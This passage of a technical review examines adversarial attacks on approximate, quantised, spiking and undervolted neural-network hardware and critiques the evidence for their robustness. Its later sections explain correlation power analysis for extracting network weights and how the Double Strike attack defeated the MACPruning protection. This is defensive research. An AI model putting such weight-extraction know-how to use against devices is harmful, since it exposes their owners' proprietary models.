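| CIFAR-10 | Exact AlexNet | 54 → 20 | 53 → 10 |

In the top row, LeNet-5 examples lower the accuracy of the approximate LeNet-5 by one point and that of the approximate AlexNet by 24. The claim rests on comparisons of this kind. The bottom row goes against it, since AlexNet examples lower the accuracy of the approximate AlexNet by 43 points and that of the approximate LeNet-5 by only 34.

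An attacker has one target and must choose which network to build the examples on, so the two sources should be compared for the same target rather than along a row. The matching architecture was the better source for AlexNet on MNIST and LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, and the worse one in the other two cases. On this evidence, knowing the architecture made no consistent difference.

Some of the clean accuracies are too low to trust. A simple linear classifier gets about 92% on MNIST, but the approximate AlexNet got 67%. The same network got 53% on CIFAR-10, although Siddique and Hoque had rejected multipliers that scored below 75%. When a network is this weak, many images lie near its decision boundary, where almost any disturbance changes the label.

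The fall in accuracy from 98% to 9% is even harder to believe. With the same budget, adversarial examples built on the exact version of LeNet-5 lowered the approximate version's accuracy by only one point, so examples built on AlexNet, an unrelated network, should not lower it by 89. The images may have been scaled differently for AlexNet, which would make the same ε a larger change. The table doesn't support a claim that attackers do better when they know less about the target network.

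### Quantisation and approximation together

Under an $L_\infty$ PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.20, converting the exact LeNet-5 from floating point to 8 bits raised its accuracy by 58 percentage points. Replacing the exact 8-bit multiplier with the approximate multiplier M8 then lowered accuracy by 35 points, from 59% to 24%. Siddique and Hoque conclude that approximation counteracts the robustness gained from quantisation.

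The conflict occurs only with particular multipliers. M8 removed about three fifths of the gain, but M3 and M5 removed none of it.

The 58-point gain is also weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the 8-bit network. The attacker built the examples on the floating-point network and transferred them to the 8-bit one, so quantisation may only have spoiled examples made for different arithmetic. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that Guesmi and colleagues found that every example they tried carried over to bfloat16, which keeps about as many significant digits as an 8-bit number. If the examples in the later study had ended only just past the decision boundary, that would explain the difference, but the paper doesn't report their margins.

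### Approximate spiking networks

Neurons in a spiking neural network send brief pulses, called spikes, instead of ordinary numbers. Each neuron adds its inputs to a running total, the membrane potential, and emits a spike when the total crosses a threshold. The network receives the same image for a set number of time steps. A neuron that doesn't spike triggers little computation, so these networks suit devices with very small batteries.

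Ahmad, Siddique and Hoque (2023), in *Security-Aware Approximate Spiking Neural Networks*, approximated a spiking neural network by deleting connections whose weights fell below a cut-off, called the approximation level, but kept multiplication exact. The attacker built adversarial examples on the original network without knowing the approximation level, the neurons' firing threshold or the number of time steps.

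The results below are for MNIST with PGD at a budget of 0.9.

| Approximation level | No attack | Under PGD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 96 | 89 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 77 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The second row is the useful one because the approximate network still worked before the attack. The basic iterative method gave a similar gap, with the approximate network losing 22 points and the exact one 14. At level 0.1 the network misread half of the clean digits, so nobody would deploy it, but the abstract's 72% accuracy loss comes from this network. Ahmad and colleagues measure that loss from the exact network's clean accuracy of 97%, so the approximation alone accounts for about 45 of those points.

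The exact network's 89% is also suspicious because, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. Either the paper measures ε on another scale, or PGD failed to find changes well within its budget.

### Two repairs

The first defense that Ahmad and colleagues propose is precision scaling. They store the weights with fewer bits and search for the combination of precision, threshold, time steps and approximation level that is most robust to attack. According to the abstract, this reduces the accuracy loss from 72% to 17%.

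Most of that improvement came from lowering the approximation level from 0.1 to 0.01. The repaired network also used 8-bit weights, but these reduced its score under attack to 80%, compared with 88% for a network with full 32-bit weights and the same approximation level, threshold and time steps. Lower precision did help at a threshold of 0.75, where the scores were 84% with 32-bit weights, 89% with 16-bit and 92% with 8-bit.

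The results also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the repair. At level 0.01, a threshold of 0.25 and 32 time steps, one chart shows 77% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.9, and another shows 88% at the larger budget of 1.0. This unexplained 11-point difference is larger than the nine-point gap between the exact and approximate networks.

The search's best setting, a threshold of 1.0 with 48 time steps, kept 97% accuracy under PGD. In the chart of unattacked exact networks, the same setting scored 10%, no better than guessing, presumably because that network failed to train. When single runs can fail this badly, picking the best of 63 combinations of threshold and time steps, at three precisions each, will partly favor lucky runs. Ahmad and colleagues would need to retrain each setting several times to show that the winner is more robust.

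The other repair is a filter for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. On a dataset of hand gestures, two attacks designed for such cameras lowered the approximate network's accuracy from 92% to 12% and 10%. The filter rounds the events and deletes those that have too little in common with nearby events in space and time. With the filter, accuracy recovered to 90.0% and 91.1%.

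Under both attacks, the exact network's accuracy collapsed almost as much as the approximate network's, so the experiment is more evidence about event cameras than about approximation. One of the attacks adds events along the border of the image, which are easy to filter out. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and places false events where they look like part of the gesture.

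### Weak attacks on spiking networks

A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore attack these networks with the stand-in method, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven such curves and found that the choice strongly affected how often the attack succeeded.

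Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, explain the difficulty as a trade-off. A sharp curve is close to the real jump, but its slope vanishes for any neuron far from its threshold. A flat curve keeps a usable slope but describes the neuron badly. They therefore set the sharpness α separately for each neuron, time step and image:

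$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}|u|}$$

Here $u$ is the distance between the membrane potential and the threshold, averaged over the steps of the attack so far, and ω controls how much gradient vanishing the attacker will accept. Neurons that stay near their threshold get a sharp curve, and the others get a flatter one. The full method adds a small correction for how much $u$ varies. A second change shrinks the step for pixels whose gradient keeps oscillating.

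With a budget of 8/255, a standard attack succeeded 75.4% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, and the new attack succeeded 88.4% of the time. The step rule didn't help when used with the old curve, so most of the gain came from the better gradient. The new attack also raised the success rate from 78.5% to 98.6% for a newer type of neuron that processes all time steps at once. An older attack did slightly better when the network encoded its input randomly.

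In a paper at a 2026 computer-vision conference, Wang and colleagues report that attack success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, whereas earlier comparisons of attack methods had used ten. They conclude that researchers have greatly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

They didn't test approximate networks, but their result is directly relevant to the 7-point and 16-point losses. Ahmad and colleagues don't report which smooth curve their PGD attack used. If a better attack brought both networks' accuracy close to zero, the difference between them would disappear. The 2023 results are therefore poor evidence about how much deleting connections helps an attacker, though they are good evidence that it can damage a spiking network.

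### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Siddique and Hoque agree with Guesmi and colleagues on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups built adversarial examples on an exact network and tested them on an approximate one, but nearly everything else about their experiments differed.

| | Guesmi and colleagues | Siddique and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit whole numbers |
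| Mean error, as a share of the largest product | 8% (AMA5), 3% (HEAP) | 1.54% (M8), 1.12% (M7) |
| LeNet-5's clean accuracy | Down 0.3 points or less | Down 0 to 8 points |
| Perturbation budget | Not stated for the transfer tests | 0 to 2 |
| Examples counted | Only those that fool the exact network | All |
| Compared with | The floating-point network | The exact 8-bit network |

The difference in baseline, shown in the last row, can reverse a conclusion by itself. In the later study, quantisation raised LeNet-5's accuracy under $L_\infty$ PGD at 0.20 by 58 points to 59%, so the floating-point network must have kept about 1%. With M8, accuracy was 24%. M8 therefore looks protective when compared with the floating-point network, as in the earlier study, but harmful when compared with the exact 8-bit network. The second comparison matters more to a chip designer, whose realistic alternative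 is an exact 8-bit chip.

That doesn't explain away the earlier result. Exact bfloat16 arithmetic blocked nothing, so the approximate multipliers had an effect of their own.

Error size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the protective multipliers had larger average errors than M8 but reduced clean accuracy less. The number format may explain the difference. Guesmi and colleagues kept the exponents exact and approximated only the mantissas, which always start with a 1. A small product therefore gets a small error, and a multiplier that makes every product about a third too large mostly rescales the scores without changing the label.

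An 8-bit whole number has no exponent, so the format does not guarantee that a multiplier's errors shrink with its inputs. A nearly black pixel enters the multiplier as 5, and its product with any 8-bit weight is at most 1,275. M8's mean error over all input pairs is about 1,000, though its errors on small inputs may be lower. The lack of an exponent would explain why the later study saw more damage to clean accuracy, and perhaps why M9 was so sensitive to a slightly raised background.

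The number of bits probably matters less than the exponent. When Guesmi and colleagues rebuilt their design for bfloat16, with a mantissa multiplier of only 8 × 8 bits, its errors followed the same pattern as before.

The direction of a multiplier's error is a weaker candidate explanation. The AMA5 multiplier nearly always overshoots and HEAP usually doesn't, yet they blocked PGD examples about equally well. Siddique and Hoque don't report which way their multipliers err, so readers can't check whether the harmful ones err in the same direction.

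Attack strength probably explains part of the disagreement. Siddique and Hoque found that the two iterative gradient attacks reduced the accuracy of every LeNet-5 to 0% once the $L_\infty$ budget reached 0.25. The earlier tests included several minimum-change attacks, which arithmetic errors disrupt most easily.

Clean accuracy matters as well, and the results of *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers*, which tested six 8-bit approximate multipliers, are consistent with this. DRUM-3, which keeps only three of the eight bits, lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.5% to 86.2%. Under attack, the network's accuracy with DRUM-3 was up to 30 points lower than the exact network's, even at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.005. With multipliers that kept clean accuracy within about a point of the exact network's, accuracy under attack was sometimes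 up to 10 points higher than the exact network's and sometimes 8 points lower.

Those smaller differences may be chance. The paper used only a subset of the test images, and its changes for LeNet-5 are all multiples of 1.5625 points, which is one image in 64. A test on 64 images is large enough to detect DRUM-3's collapse but too small to reliably detect a gain of a few points. M6 also shows that a drop in clean accuracy doesn't always mean a larger loss under attack.

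Most likely, large errors that mostly preserve the order of the scores can make fragile attacks fail, while errors that have already narrowed the margins between scores help the attacker. A chip's number format and multiplier design together determine which kind of error it produces. No published experiment varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

### An experiment to separate the causes

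A researcher could do this in one experiment by running the same trained LeNet-5 with the exact multiplier, an AMA5 array, M8 and M9, each in both bfloat16 and 8-bit formats. The same table of 65,536 products works for both formats because the bfloat16 mantissa multiplier and the multiplier in an 8-bit chip are both 8 × 8 circuits.

To isolate the direction of error, the researcher would add a mirrored version of each approximate multiplier:

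$$M'(w,x) = 2wx - M(w,x)$$

The mirrored multiplier keeps the size of every error but reverses its sign, so if the original returns 11 for 3 × 3, the mirrored one returns 7. The test runs in software, so the mirrored circuit doesn't need to exist.

The researcher would then test all 14 networks on the same adversarial examples, built once on the floating-point original at a range of budgets, with their margins recorded. Only images that every network labels correctly without an attack would be scored, so that differences in clean accuracy don't distort the comparison. A second set of examples, built separately for each network with exact multiplication in the backward pass, would show whether any protection remains when the attacker knows the arithmetic.

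Each possible cause would produce a different result. If number format is responsible, M9 should stop collapsing in bfloat16, and the AMA5 array should become harmful with whole numbers. If the circuit matters more, each multiplier should behave the same in both formats. If direction matters, the mirrored versions should differ from the originals. If the earlier protection came from weak attacks, it should shrink as the margins of the examples become more negative.

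*Exploring DNN Robustness* used an emulator that looks up products in a table. On a laptop processor, a single evaluation took 15 seconds for LeNet-5 and 88 seconds for ResNet-50. At that speed, testing 14 networks with three attacks at ten budgets each would take 420 evaluations, or under two hours for LeNet-5 and about ten hours for ResNet-50. Larger test sets would take longer, and the emulator would have to be extended to support bfloat16.

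## Experiments with tuned, mixed and random approximation

Guesmi and colleagues, like Siddique and Hoque, measured how well attacks worked against fixed multipliers. Later researchers chose the approximation with attacks in mind. Some searched for the best multiplier for each layer, some combined several multipliers, and others made the errors random so that an attacker couldn't predict them.

### One multiplier for the whole network

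*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* tested six multiplier designs, one at a time, in every convolution layer of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and in every layer of a LeNet-5 for MNIST digits. Two were DRUM multipliers, including DRUM-3. The other four were versions of scaleTRIM, which shortens its inputs like DRUM but can also correct the result using a small table.

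The abstract reports a loss of up to 7% in clean accuracy and a gain of up to 10% under attack, but these figures come from different multipliers and don't describe a single trade-off. DRUM-3 caused the 7-point loss on ResNet-50 and also did worst under attack. The 10-point gain on ResNet-50 came from scaleTRIM(3,0), which lowered clean accuracy by only one point, from 93.5% to 92.5%. On VGG-19, the same multiplier lost 10 points under a PGD attack.

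All the changes reported for the two larger networks are even numbers of percentage points. That would fit a test on 50 images, where a 10-point gain is five images. The attacks are nominally white-box, but the paper doesn't explain how the attacks computed gradients through the multipliers' look-up tables. The basic iterative method also used a step of 0.2 at budgets as small as 0.005, so a single step could be 40 times the budget.

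### A different multiplier for each layer

A journal successor, *Robust DCNN* (2026), uses the genetic algorithm NSGA-II to choose a multiplier for each layer. The algorithm combines and mutates candidate designs and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. For ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 0.15, the abstract reports gains of 31% in accuracy and 30% in robustness over the exact network.

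The first gain is too large to be an improvement in clean accuracy over a good network. The exact ResNet-50 in the 2024 experiments started at 93.5%, so it could gain at most 6.5 points. Either the exact baseline was much weaker this time or "accuracy" refers to something other than clean accuracy.

*Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense* (Elias, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, describes a similar search in more detail. Its multiplier has 256 levels of approximation, each forcing more of the low-order columns to zero. A ResNet-32 with 31 adjustable layers therefore has more than $10^{74}$ possible settings. Each run of NSGA-II covered 30 generations of 50 candidates and took about 14 hours on a laptop.

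The network had 8-bit weights from quantisation-aware training, which rounds the numbers during training so that the network adapts to the rounding. Elias then added two rounds of adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Multipliers in ResNet-32 | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91.3% | 53.7% |
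| Milder approximation | 90.4% | 58.0% |
| Stronger approximation | 88.8% | 60.7% |

The attacker in this test knew the architecture but had different weights, taken from a 32-bit network without adversarial training. In a separate test on exact multipliers, Elias gave the attacker a copy that also had adversarial training, and accuracy under the basic iterative method fell from about 45% to between 13% and 16%. That drop is several times larger than any gain from the search, which was never run against the stronger attacker. The search also scored every candidate against the same prepared attack, so the best candidates may be partly fitted to it.

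The figures in Elias's thesis indicate that the network's robustness came from weights the attacker didn't have, though Elias credits quantisation with most of it. Under a fast gradient attack, a ResNet-8 with the attacker's weights scored 2.5% in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.3% in 8-bit arithmetic, so rounding the arithmetic gave no protection by itself. With separately trained 8-bit weights, it scored about 18% in either format.

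Even so, the search is evidence against Siddique and Hoque's proposed general rule that approximation cancels the benefits of quantisation, because approximation added a few points against a weak attacker when the settings were chosen for that purpose.

### Several multipliers and a vote

*Increasing Robustness against Adversarial Attacks through Ensemble of Approximate Multipliers* (2022) belongs to a line of work in which the same network runs on several multipliers. In the ensemble Elias describes, the floating-point multiplier contains one exact and up to 12 approximate versions of its compressors, the small circuits that add up columns of bits, and a selector picks one version for each run. The device classifies the image once with each version and averages the outputs or takes a majority vote.

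On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy under attack by 15 to 45 points, depending on the attack. However, classifying an image with all 12 approximate versions takes 13 times as long. Even if each approximate run used half the energy of an exact one, classifying one image would use as much energy as seven exact runs. According to *Exploring DNN Robustness*, the tests used only simple networks, with at most three convolution layers.

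These versions make different errors, unlike the identical copies in ordinary redundancy, but their averaged output is still a fixed function of the image. An attacker who knows the multipliers can add up the losses of all 13 versions and attack the total. The earlier defence that combined networks of different precision failed against an attack on its combined output, so an ensemble of multipliers should first be tested against this kind of attack.

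### Random errors from low voltage

In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) proposed protecting malware detectors with the timing errors caused by lowering the supply voltage. They argued that the randomness makes a detector provably harder to copy by querying it. They then applied the idea to image classifiers.

For the second project, *SecureVolt*, by Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, repeated the same multiplications on an Intel processor while lowering its voltage in steps of one millivolt. Errors appeared between 103 and 145 millivolts below normal. Their position in the result varied, and a pair of numbers that gave a wrong product in one run sometimes gave the right one in the next. Addition and the other operations tested produced no errors, because their circuits are shorter and finish sooner.

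They then simulated errors at these rates in five networks. The attacker had full access to the network with errors. The table shows accuracy at a rate of one error per 100,000 operations, with PGD limited by the $L_\infty$ norm.

| Network and images | Exact, no attack | With errors, no attack | With errors, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 96.1% | about 93% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 84.8% | about 83% |
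| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 69.8% | about 69% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7% | 77.7% | about 77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.5% | 70.1% | about 70% |

PGD with full access lowered these networks' accuracy by at most three points, which almost certainly means that the attack failed to find damaging changes. The LeNet-5 that kept 93% accuracy under PGD kept only 25% under the label-only HopSkipJump attack, though HopSkipJump had a larger budget (0.27, compared with at most 0.15 for PGD). Islam and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that the networks resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and suggest that the random errors disturb the gradient. This effect is known as gradient masking and has a standard remedy.

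Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, use low voltage to defend against adversarial examples in two ways. The simpler method runs the network only at low voltage, which restored the correct label for 50–55% of adversarial examples on average and used about 30% less energy. The other method classifies each image twice, once at normal voltage and once at low voltage, and raises an alarm if the labels differ. It detected 90% of adversarial examples on a VGG-16 for ImageNet and 77% on a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, but used about 70% more energy than a single run at normal voltage.

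The correction worked much better against some attacks than others. In one ImageNet test, it repaired 65% of the examples from a Carlini-Wagner attack but only 10% of those from the fast gradient method. Majumdar and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One added random noise while building the examples, and the other built them on a second device with its own errors. The alarm still caught at least 81% of these examples. The team doesn't report tests in which the attacker had the victim's own device or raised the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ should make both runs agree on the same wrong label.

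None of these experiments shows the defence working on a real undervolted chip. Islam and colleagues measured errors on a processor but simulated the networks. Majumdar and colleagues' test board kept crashing at low voltage, so they flipped bits deliberately instead. Omidi and colleagues found that even at the lowest stable voltage of an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, a trained network's accuracy was almost the same as at normal voltage, because the errors were too small to change its predictions. Undervolting such a card saves power but gives no protection at run time.

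Omidi and colleagues therefore use low voltage only during training, where small errors can add up over many steps. They trained a LeNet, a VGG-6 and a MobileNetV3 this way and attacked them with 100 steps of white-box PGD. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate than those trained at normal voltage at every attack budget where either still worked, with and without adversarial training, and the card used 34–39% less power. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest network.

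Since the finished network runs without random errors, this test avoids the main weakness of the other undervolting results. But tiny differences early in training can lead to quite different networks. Omidi and colleagues matched the starting weights and random seeds of each pair, but don't report how much the results vary across repeated pairs, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is due to voltage.

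### Averaging over the errors

Random error can stop a single attack attempt in two ways. It disturbs the gradient while the attacker builds the adversarial example, and it may push the finished example back across the decision boundary when the device classifies it. Both effects are strongest for examples with a small margin.

Let $r$ stand for the random errors in one run. The attacker's answer to the first problem is to attack the average loss, whose gradient they can estimate from $K$ runs:

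$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x J(x,l;r_k)$$

Averaging the gradient over $K$ runs keeps the part common to all runs and shrinks the random part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the random part of a single run is three times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, one run gives $\cos\theta = 1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so a step achieves about a third of its full effect. With 100 runs, the random part is 0.3 times as long as the true gradient and $\cos\theta$ is 0.96.

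This takes 100 times as much computing, but the attacker can do it in advance on their own machines. If the errors have little bias, the attacker may not need to simulate them, because the exact network's gradient should be close to the average. Averaging also helps with the second problem because it favours examples that fool the network under most of the errors, and these are further past the boundary.

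Islam and colleagues don't report an averaging attack. Omidi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SecureVolt, acknowledge in the newer paper that averaging recovers usable gradients from randomised defences. The high scores for the undervolted networks therefore can't be taken as white-box robustness.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomness makes defences more robust. They fixed the seed in three defences that add random noise to the image, so that each used the same noise every time. Two of the three were about as robust as before. The third, which removes the noise again with an image generator, fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%, but recovered to 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes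 from the other parts of these defences.

They accept that randomness can hinder black-box attackers who build an adversarial example by querying the device, since noisy answers make it harder to tell whether a small change to the input helped. This is probably the strongest argument for undervolting as a defence.

### Trying again

An attacker who has a finished example doesn't need to improve it if the device's errors change. Submitting it again may be enough. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

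$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If a defence blocks four attempts out of five ($q = 0.2$), the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 67% after five tries, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Lucas and colleagues showed this effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy kept falling as the attacker repeated the same images, while the accuracy of the version with fixed noise stayed level.

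The calculation requires the chance of success for a particular image on a particular device. Published success rates are averages over many images, and very different sets of individual chances can produce the same average.

| How a 20% average arises | Success within 1 try | Success within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every image works 20% of the time | 20% | 89% |
| Half the images work 40% of the time, the rest never | 20% | 50% |
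| One image in five always works, the rest never | 20% | 20% |

The last row describes a deterministic chip, where repeating an image is pointless. An undervolted chip may match any row of the table. Islam and colleagues saw errors change between runs of the same multiplication, but Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors differed between chips and recurred in the same places within one chip. If errors recur, ten tries on one car are little better than one, but ten cars of the same model passing the same altered sign would still give the attacker ten nearly independent tries.

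Tries made close together are also not fully independent, because the chip processes consecutive video frames at about the same temperature and the images are nearly identical. To estimate the real risk, a tester has to present the same example to the same chip many times, under the conditions in which an attacker would use it.

The definition of success matters just as much. If each of ten independent tries has a 20% chance of producing a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label is 89%, but the chance of six or more is only 0.6%. Independent errors would therefore help a device that acts on a majority of frames, as long as each frame is more likely to be right than wrong, but they would not help a door lock that opens after one accepted face.

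### Switching at random

A chip can also change its arithmetic at random from image to image, which security engineers call a moving target. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, tested this by varying numerical precision. Their chip multiplies exactly, but it uses a randomly selected precision between 4 and 16 bits for each image. They adversarially trained the network at randomly chosen precisions so that it works at all of them.

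The defence depends on attacks transferring poorly from one precision to another. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a small ResNet with ordinary adversarial training kept 51.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the version that switched precision kept 65.2%. Fu and colleagues then built each adversarial example on the average output of all the precisions, which is how the averaging attack works against a defence with few options. This reduced the switching version's accuracy to 60.1% and its gain from 14 points to about nine. Clean accuracy was 82% with and without switching.

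This experiment doesn't measure the added threat from repeated tries. With 13 precisions to choose from, an image that fools the network at only two of them has a 15% chance of succeeding on the first try, but an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An image is safe against an attacker who keeps trying only if the network labels it correctly at every precision.

No published study appears to have tested random switching between approximate multipliers in this way, although suitable circuits exist. The multiplier in Elias's thesis can change its level of approximation from one clock cycle to the next, and the processor by Kumar and colleagues can switch between exact and approximate multiplication.

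### What randomness costs a safety assessor

If voltage errors make a test car misread a sign, engineers who replay the image may get the right label, and then can't tell whether they have fixed the problem. Random switching between precisions or multipliers is easier to debug, because the chip can record which one it used and engineers can select it again.

Random error also multiplies the number of tests needed. One run shows what a deterministic chip does with a given image, but a random chip needs about three million error-free trials on each image to show an error rate below one in a million. Lucas and colleagues point out that in security tests, fixed behaviour lets an evaluator search systematically near an image for inputs that fool the network, while randomness can hide them.

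The error rate's sensitivity to voltage makes this worse. On the processor that Islam and colleagues measured, the number of multiplications before the first error fell from about a billion at 107 millivolts below normal to about 100,000 at 115, a 10,000-fold change over 8 millivolts. Raising the error rate a hundredfold from their usual setting would cut AlexNet's clean accuracy from 84.8% to 19.3%. They recommend calibrating each device separately and adjusting the voltage as the temperature changes, so an assessor would have to certify that voltage control system as well as the network.

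In one of the ImageNet tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the check raised false alarms on about one clean image in ten. At that rate, a camera running at 30 frames per second would trigger about three false alarms every second.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training on exact hardware has none of these problems at run time, and researchers routinely test it against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. In 2021 experiments by Fu and colleagues, two adversarially trained networks had 47.2% and 51.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Random precision switching raised their accuracy to 54.6% and 58.5%. Larger networks on exact hardware, trained with millions of generated images, have since passed 70% on the same test.

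The switching results come closest to that standard, but they concern exact multiplication at varying precision. On the smaller network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 54.6%, while the attack that Fu and colleagues designed to target their own defence reduced it to 60.1%. A version of AutoAttack that averages over the precisions would probably reduce accuracy further, but they don't report one.

No design with approximate multipliers appears to have been tested this way. The search in Elias's thesis included adversarial training but only a transferred attack, the 2024 multiplier experiments used no adversarial training, and the undervolting studies used PGD, Carlini-Wagner and similar attacks without averaging. A fair test would take one of the best adversarially trained networks, run it with exact and approximate 8-bit multipliers, and attack both versions with AutoAttack and with an attack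 that uses the product table. Manufacturers who need robustness today have much better evidence for adversarial training on an exact chip than for approximate hardware.

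## Attacks on the hardware itself: leaked information and altered designs

The attacks described so far change only the input. An attacker with access to the device, or a part in making it, can also measure the chip while it runs to learn the network's weights, alter the circuit before it reaches the customer, or alter the network so that it fails only on certain hardware. Researchers have demonstrated all three, but only in laboratories and simulations, and mostly on small circuits or ordinary processors.

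### How power use reveals weights

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes. Storing a number with more ones in binary, or changing more bits of a stored number, tends to take more energy. Power use is therefore a side channel, a physical behaviour of a device that leaks information.

Correlation power analysis uses this leak to find weights. The attacker feeds known inputs to the device and records its power use for each one as a trace. For every value the weight could have, the attacker calculates the products the chip would compute and counts the 1 bits in each. The true value is usually the one whose counts correlate most strongly with the traces.

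Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker sends the inputs 3, 5 and 11. A weight of 3 gives the products 9, 15 and 33, which in binary contain two, four and two ones. A weight of 5 gives 15, 25 and 55, which contain four, three and five. If the power use is low, high and low again, the weight is probably 3. A weight of 6 would give the same pattern, because doubling a number shifts its bits without changing the number of ones. This ambiguity mainly affects a neuron's first weight, whose product the chip adds to a total of zero.

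For later weights, the attacker predicts the running total. If the total so far is $a$ and the next input is $x$, a candidate weight $w$ predicts a new total of

$$a + wx$$

The attacker can only calculate $a$ by knowing all the earlier weights, so an early mistake can spoil later predictions.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) considers quantised and binary networks especially exposed because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, while a 32-bit weight has more than four billion. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering even a 32-bit floating-point weight from a few hundred traces, after first measuring how that type of device leaks.

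Accelerators are harder targets than microcontrollers because they perform many multiplications at once. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), the attacker must either predict the combined effect of all the weights in use or hold a small electromagnetic probe over individual processing elements.

### Whether approximate circuits leak more or less

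*Side channel attacks vs approximate computing* (Regazzoni and Polian, 2020) discussed how side-channel attacks might differ on approximate circuits and called the security of these circuits largely unexplored. *Security of Approximate Neural Networks against Power Side-channel Attacks* (Japa, Miskelly and colleagues, 2025) later reported measurements from attacks on a neural network's processing elements, which used either exact arithmetic or one of three kinds of approximation: overclocking, lowered voltage or simplified circuits.

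With exact arithmetic, the attack needed 48 traces. The least protective option, a simplified circuit at 25% approximation, raised this to 200, and some settings raised it above 1,024. The traces' signal-to-noise ratio fell quickly as the approximation increased. Lowering the voltage gave the best combination of security, power and speed.

Increasing the number of traces needed from 48 to 200 would hardly delay an attacker who has the device, since a camera that classifies 30 images per second produces 200 traces in about seven seconds. The settings that require more than 1,024 traces may be much better, because 1,024 is only a lower limit.

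The attacker's knowledge of the arithmetic matters here too. On an approximate chip, the running total becomes $a + M(w,x)$, where $M$ is the approximate product. For 3 × 3, a Mitchell multiplier returns 8, which has one 1 in binary, while an attacker who assumes exact multiplication predicts 9, which has two. Such wrong predictions may account for part of any measured protection, and an attacker with the product table would not make them.

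An attacker who already has the weights could in principle reverse the method and test which known multiplier design best predicts the traces. This would reveal the design, which is the one thing a partial-knowledge attacker lacks. The list of candidates might be short because many approximate multipliers come from public libraries.

### MACPruning, a protection that leaked

The usual protections against power analysis mix random numbers into the calculation, shuffle its order or keep the chip's power use steady. All of them require extra time, energy or chip area. In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, which was meant to protect the weights while reducing computation.

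MACPruning applies to a network's first layer. The device always processes the pixels that the designer has marked as most important for accuracy, and it skips each of the others at random, for example half the time. The attacker then doesn't know which products are in the running total, and the device uses the same weight at a different moment in each run. Ding and colleagues concluded that the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially.

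In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues showed that the skipping is visible in the traces. The processor executes different instructions depending on whether a pixel is important, unimportant but processed, or skipped, so each case leaves a pattern of a different length and shape. An attacker who recognises these patterns can tell which pixels the device processed and realign the traces.

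Casalino and colleagues tested this on a Cortex-M4, a common small microcontroller, running a simple 8-bit network with five neurons in its first layer. They attacked seven weights in each neuron, 35 in all, using 50,000 traces per experiment.

| Device and attack | Important weights recovered | Unimportant weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, standard attack | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
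| MACPruning, standard attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, new attack | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

MACPruning worked well against an attacker who ignored the patterns but gave no measurable protection against one who used them. Unimportant weights were unexpectedly recoverable because the processor leaked information about one weight while it handled the next. An unimportant weight therefore leaked whenever an important one followed it.

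Casalino and colleagues made the attack easier by assuming, for each weight, that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier ones correctly. They left out each neuron's first weight and didn't attack the deeper layers. They had to rebuild the protection from its published description because Ding and colleagues had not released their code.

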